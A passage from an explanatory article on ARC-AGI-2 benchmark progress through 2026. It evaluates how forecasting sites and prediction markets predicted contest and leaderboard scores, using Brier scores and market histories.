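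The same question had arisen about o3. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, and Chollet's December 2024 post acknowledged that ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. One way to measure the training's effect would be to give the same model equally difficult puzzles in an unfamiliar format and see how far its score fell.

Nguyen and Trinh provide limited evidence from NVARC's model, which had already been trained extensively on ARC-like puzzles. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Training on up to 95,993 artificial tasks did not produce a higher score. The artificial tasks differed from real ones in several ways; for example, the output grid was the same size as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Training on real ARC puzzles therefore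 seems to help more than training on puzzles in general, but a gain of under three points in a small model is weak evidence about Deep Think.

ARC Prize nevertheless called the progress real. Each hidden task has its own rule, so a model that solves it must do more than recall an answer, even if it has practised on similar puzzles. Knoop wrote that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems they hadn't met before. He also cited a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a major programming contest, where familiarity with coloured grids would not help. He questioned how far the ability extended beyond subjects the models already knew well. ARC Prize therefore replaced the grid puzzles with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

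## What forecasters and prediction markets expected

ARC Prize didn't predict when AI systems would solve ARC-AGI-2, but users of forecasting sites estimated the probability of specific scores by specific dates. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus combine their users' estimates. On Manifold, people bet play money on outcomes, and the market price serves as a probability. Some of these forecasts came from fewer than 20 people. Each forecast needs a date because some prices moved by 30 percentage points within weeks.

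### The 2025 Kaggle contest

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) ran from 18 July to 4 November and had 17 forecasters. Their final combined forecast was a 54% chance that the winning score would be at least 20% but less than 30%. NVARC won with 24.03%, which was within that range.

The Brier score measures how good such a forecast was. For each possible answer, it takes the gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. It then squares the gaps and adds them up:

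Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The Good Judgment question had eight ranges:

- The correct range, 20% to 30%, adds (0.54 − 1)² = 0.2116.
- The next range up, 30% to 45%, had a 28% chance and adds 0.28² = 0.0784.
- The next range down, 15% to 20%, had a 13% chance and adds 0.13² = 0.0169.
- The other five ranges had 1% or 2% each and add 0.0008 together.

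The total is 0.31, much better than the 0.875 that equal probabilities for all eight ranges would have scored. But the forecasters could watch the contest's public standings until the question closed.

Manifold's traders were too optimistic. Around mid-September, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* implied an expected winning score of 41.5% and a 23% chance of the correct range. Its ranges differ from Good Judgment Open's, but both sets can be merged into three: below 20%, 20% to 30%, and above 30%. On those ranges, Good Judgment Open scores 0.34 and Manifold 1.12, where lower is better. Manifold therefore did worse than equal probabilities, which would score 0.67, though its forecast came seven weeks before Good Judgment Open's.

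The same prices implied a chance of about 25% that the winning score would be 50% or more. A separate Manifold market on that outcome, *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, was at 16% at the time. Traders could have profited by betting until the gap closed, so few of them can have been paying close attention. The second market fell from 21% in June to 6% at the end of October and resolved NO on 5 December.

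Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was about the top score in the public standings on 31 August. When it closed on 1 August, the median forecast was 23.95%, with half the probability between 21.96% and 26.68%. Giotto.ai led the standings at one point with 27.08%, slightly above that range. ARC Prize gives no date for that score, so we can't tell from it how accurate the median was.

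Struct's *Will any AI score 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 3?*, a record of trades in one real-money market on the contest, shows 326 traders and $135,000 in trading volume. In the last trades, a share that would pay $1 if any team reached 85% on the private set cost between 0.1 and 5.8 cents.

| Forecast about the 2025 contest | Source | Date | Forecasters | Probability or estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
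| Winning score of 20% to 30% | Good Judgment Open | 4 November 2025 | 17 | 54% | Yes, 24.03% |
| Winning score | Manifold | About mid-September 2025 | 29 | 41.5% expected | 24.03% |
| Winning score of 50% or more | Manifold | 14 July 2025 | 55 | 17% | No |
| Winning score of 50% or more | Manifold | 30 October 2025 | – | 6% | No |
| Top public score on 31 August | Metaculus | 1 August 2025 | 124 | 23.95% median | Unclear |
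| 85% on the private set by 3 November | Struct | Last trades | 326 | Under 6% | No |

### Contest or leaderboard?

Some forecasters seem to have confused the ARC Prize contest with the leaderboard. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), 23 forecasters gave OpenAI a 29% chance, Google 17%, and Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta a combined 27%. They gave only 28% to "another organization", which was correct. Contest entries had to run offline, which ruled out the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it is hard to see why anyone who knew the rules would have favoured those companies.

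The wording of the question may have contributed. Good Judgment Open directed forecasters to ARC Prize's leaderboard page for the result and said it would break ties by cost per task, a figure associated with the leaderboard. The question about the winning score pointed to the same page, but the ambiguity didn't affect its answer, because the best leaderboard score when the question closed, Berman's 29.4%, was in the same range as NVARC's 24.03%. Deep Think's 45.1% came two weeks later and would have fallen two ranges higher.

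Soon after the test launched, a trader on Manifold pointed out that a commercial model might score much higher than the prize-winning entry. Others checked the $50 limit and agreed that only the contest counted. The confusion returned when a trader later brought up GPT-5 and another asked what commercial models had to do with the market. In the market on the exact winning score, a trader cited 26.0% from the leaderboard, which was Pang's score, and then wondered whether such systems could win the Kaggle prize.

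A commenter on the forum LessWrong made the same mistake in July 2025, buying shares in a contest market because they expected AI systems to improve quickly on ARC-AGI-2. The commenter then noticed that the price hadn't moved after Grok 4's record earlier that month, which led them to read the rules. Neither Grok 4 nor any commercial model that beat it would count, so they sold. They looked for a market on the leaderboard's top score but didn't find one.

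This kind of error could help explain Manifold's high forecast for the contest. The forecast of 41.5% was between the contest's actual result and the 54% that commercial models reached by the end of the year, as one would expect if some traders were predicting the contest result and others the commercial models' score. But traders who understood the rules and were too optimistic about the entrants would have produced a similar forecast.

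### Commercial models

In Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), the median forecast for ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, was July 2026. The question resolved more than a year and a half earlier, in December 2024, when o3-preview scored 87.5%. Only four people took part, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

An early market on ARC-AGI-2 did better. In Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, traders bet on whether every AI system would stay below 30%, half the average human score, for three months after launch. On 14 April 2025, they gave this an 82% chance, and the best score by the deadline was 8.6%. The market could also resolve YES if another new benchmark met the condition later in the year, so the chance for ARC-AGI-2 alone was probably slightly lower. In the comments, one trader thought three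 months was too short for AI to reach 30% but tentatively expected scores to reach 50% by the end of 2025. Another offered to bet against that at roughly even odds. The best score on the leaderboard was 54.2% by the end of the year.

The Manifold market *Google DeepMind announces a model that outperforms humans on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* required a score above 60% before 15 January 2026. On 13 September 2025, 11 traders gave it a 13% chance. The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on 12 February 2026, 28 days after the deadline.

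A simple trend would have suggested a higher chance than the market's 13%. The top score rose from about 4% in March to 15.9% on 10 July. If it had continued in a straight line on the log-odds scale, it would have reached 60% in early December 2025, about six weeks before the deadline. It was reasonable to discount this projection because the 4% was only an estimate and another company might have reached 60% first. Even so, 13% was low, and the forecast of a market with 11 traders depends heavily on who happens to take part.

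Traders were also cautious about a much longer deadline. Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* gives AI systems until 2030, and its price was 66% on 24 November 2025, six days after Deep Think scored 45.1%. The market requires a "plain transformer", the standard design of language models, without additions such as tree search. Some of the remaining 34% may reflect reasonable doubts about whether a high-scoring model would qualify, since companies don't publish their models' full designs. By 23 February 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 and Deep Think had both passed 60%, the price was 98%, although little more was known about those designs.

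The next threshold, 90%, was the subject of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which had a deadline at the end of March 2026. The market's probability reached 60% in mid-February and was back at 20% by 23 February. An automated trader put the chance at 5% or less and repeatedly bet against it, on the grounds that the best score was 54% and the remaining puzzles were the hardest. It commented that 43 days remained, which dates its comments to about 16 February, four days after Deep Think scored 84.6%. When a human trader pointed out that score, the program raised its estimate to about 40%. In early March, an automated comment still put the best single-model scores at 30% to 50%.

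Meanwhile, Confluence Labs reported 97.9% on the public tasks, using software built around a Gemini model. The market's creator then ruled that general-purpose software around a model was allowed, but software built for ARC puzzles was not. One trader objected that this changed the question after people had bet on it. Another argued that Confluence's software did nothing fundamentally different from a general coding tool. The creator had marked the ruling "not agents", apparently to show that a person had written it, but Manifold's automatic summary added a ban on agents. No qualifying score above 90% seems to have appeared before the deadline, so the program was probably right to bet against one, but not for the reasons it gave.

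Forecasts for the end of 2026 have been more accurate so far. Metaculus's median forecast for the highest score before 2027 was 96.5%, with half the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is less than one task below the median, though another system could still beat it in December. The question is part of an annual contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the rankings depend on forecasts made by 17 January, when the top score was still about 54%. The 96.5% median is from July, after Deep Think's result, so it doesn't show what forecasters had expected before that result.

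| Forecast about commercial models | Source | Date | Forecasters | Probability or estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score of 30% within three months | Manifold | 14 April 2025 | 28 | 82% | Yes, the best was 8.6% |
| A score of 70% within three months | Manifold | 7 June 2025 | – | 1% | No |
| Google DeepMind above 60% before 15 January 2026 | Manifold | 13 September 2025 | 11 | 13% | No, 28 days late |
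| Plain transformer at 60% by 2030 | Manifold | 24 November 2025 | 18 | 66% | Scores passed 60% in February 2026 |
| Above 90% before April 2026 | Manifold | 23 February 2026 | 49 | 20% | Apparently no |
| Above 90% before April 2026 | Manifold | 24 March 2026 | 63 | 18% | Apparently no |
| Above 95% by the end of 2026 | Manifold | 9 May 2026 | – | 72% | Yes, 95.8% |
| Highest score before 2027 | Metaculus | 26 July 2026 | 755 | 96.5% median | 95.8% by November |

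### The Grand Prize before 2027

Traders repeatedly changed their minds about the contest's Grand Prize. The table shows the prices in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* market. The December price may be from slightly before the date listed.

| Date | Traders | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | – | 45% |
| 7 June 2025 | – | 28% |
| 13 September 2025 | – | 30% |
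| 16 December 2025 | 70 | 55% |
| 7 February 2026 | 75 | 46% |
| 17 June 2026 | 83 | 45% |

The fall in spring 2025 makes sense because ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March and was much harder than the test it replaced. The later rise is more surprising because the 2025 contest had ended with a best score of 24.03%. Traders may have expected open models to catch up with commercial ones.

In spring 2026, an automated trader put the chance of a contest team passing 85% at about 12%, but four teams did. Its reasons were that the best contest score was 61 points short of 85%, and that ARC Prize seemed to expect nobody to win, since it had announced a third test. In log-odds, the gap was a less daunting 2.9. The leaderboard's top score had risen by about 3.0 in the 239 days up to Deep Think's preview result, and contestants had a full year between the two contests.

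ARC Prize had also changed the prize, which made the market's resolution criteria harder to apply. The criteria require ARC Prize to award some of the Grand Prize before 2027, normally for a score of at least 85%. But if ARC Prize introduces a new test or changes the accuracy threshold, the market resolves based on whether "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize" has been paid or there is a binding commitment to pay it.

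Under ARC Prize's rules in March 2026, the top score would win the grand prize, however low it was, and a score of 85% would earn a separate $200,000 bonus. By June, ARC Prize had changed the rules so that the grand prize would go to the best written account of a solution. Both versions guaranteed a grand prize in 2026 even if nobody reached 85%. A trader who relied on the clause about changes could therefore have considered YES almost certain, and might even have argued that the published rules were already a binding commitment. Anyone who thought the 85% requirement still applied had to estimate how much the contestants would improve. The price of 45% in June suggests that most traders took this second view or hadn't noticed the new rules.

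In the December results, Chen scored 91.25% on the private set and, according to EconoTimes, received the Grand Prize. This satisfies both of the disputed readings, so the market should resolve YES.

An older Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, avoided part of this problem by fixing the requirement at 85%, whatever ARC Prize did later. It was at 49% in December 2024, when traders were already worried that ARC Prize would switch to harder puzzles. ARC Prize did switch, and it stopped offering the prize for the original 2024 puzzles, so the fixed requirement couldn't help anyone who had bet on the prize being claimed. By June 2025 a market on the original puzzles, apparently the same one renamed, was at 7%.

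### Individual forecasts

Bouchard (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from 1 May, argued that AI was far from human-level general intelligence. Bouchard added in a footnote that it would be no surprise if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The top score on that date was about 54%, and Deep Think scored well above 60% six weeks later. Bouchard chose 60%, the average human score, to be generous to AI; a threshold of 85% or 100% would have been much further above the actual score. The footnote gave no probability, so even someone who thought a score of 60% by that date was quite likely could have written it.

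Bouchard's broader argument is harder to judge. Bouchard wrote that solving ARC-AGI-2 would not show that a system had general intelligence, so Deep Think's score doesn't refute the post's main claim. But the post also called the leaderboard the best measure of progress towards general intelligence that Bouchard knew of, and predicted that models would be only "somewhat better" in two years. By that measure, progress was much faster than predicted. In January 2026, Bouchard put more weight on useful real-world tasks and on the risk that companies train models for particular benchmarks.

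Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. It noted that these expectations don't have to go together, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still consider them a poor guide to general ability.

The LessWrong commenter who sold the contest shares was more optimistic, arguing that if models already solve 30% of a benchmark, they are capable of that kind of task, and more of the same work should bring them close to the maximum. The commenter therefore recommended finding supposedly hard tests with scores above 10% and betting on faster progress than the market expected, with ARC-AGI-2 as the obvious example. The advice excluded tests with separate tiers of difficulty, where a model might solve all the easy problems and none of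 the hard ones.

The commenter's theory was right about the leaderboard, where scores rose from 15.9% to 84.6% in seven months. It eventually held for the contest too, but it gave no timetable, and a bet on the 2025 contest would have lost. ARC-AGI-1 is a partial counterexample, because its record took about four years to rise from 20% to 34%. Those scores came mostly from purpose-built programs, though, and the commenter was writing about language models, which improved much faster once they passed 10%.

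There was a reasonable argument that no system would score above 95%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* had raised the possibility that ambiguous tasks limit the achievable score. Soon after the launch, a trader on Manifold noted that ARC Prize had corrected 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. If the hidden tasks had contained errors at the same rate and nobody had fixed them, a system that reasoned perfectly could have been limited to about 93%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, so at most five tasks in the semi-private set could have such errors.
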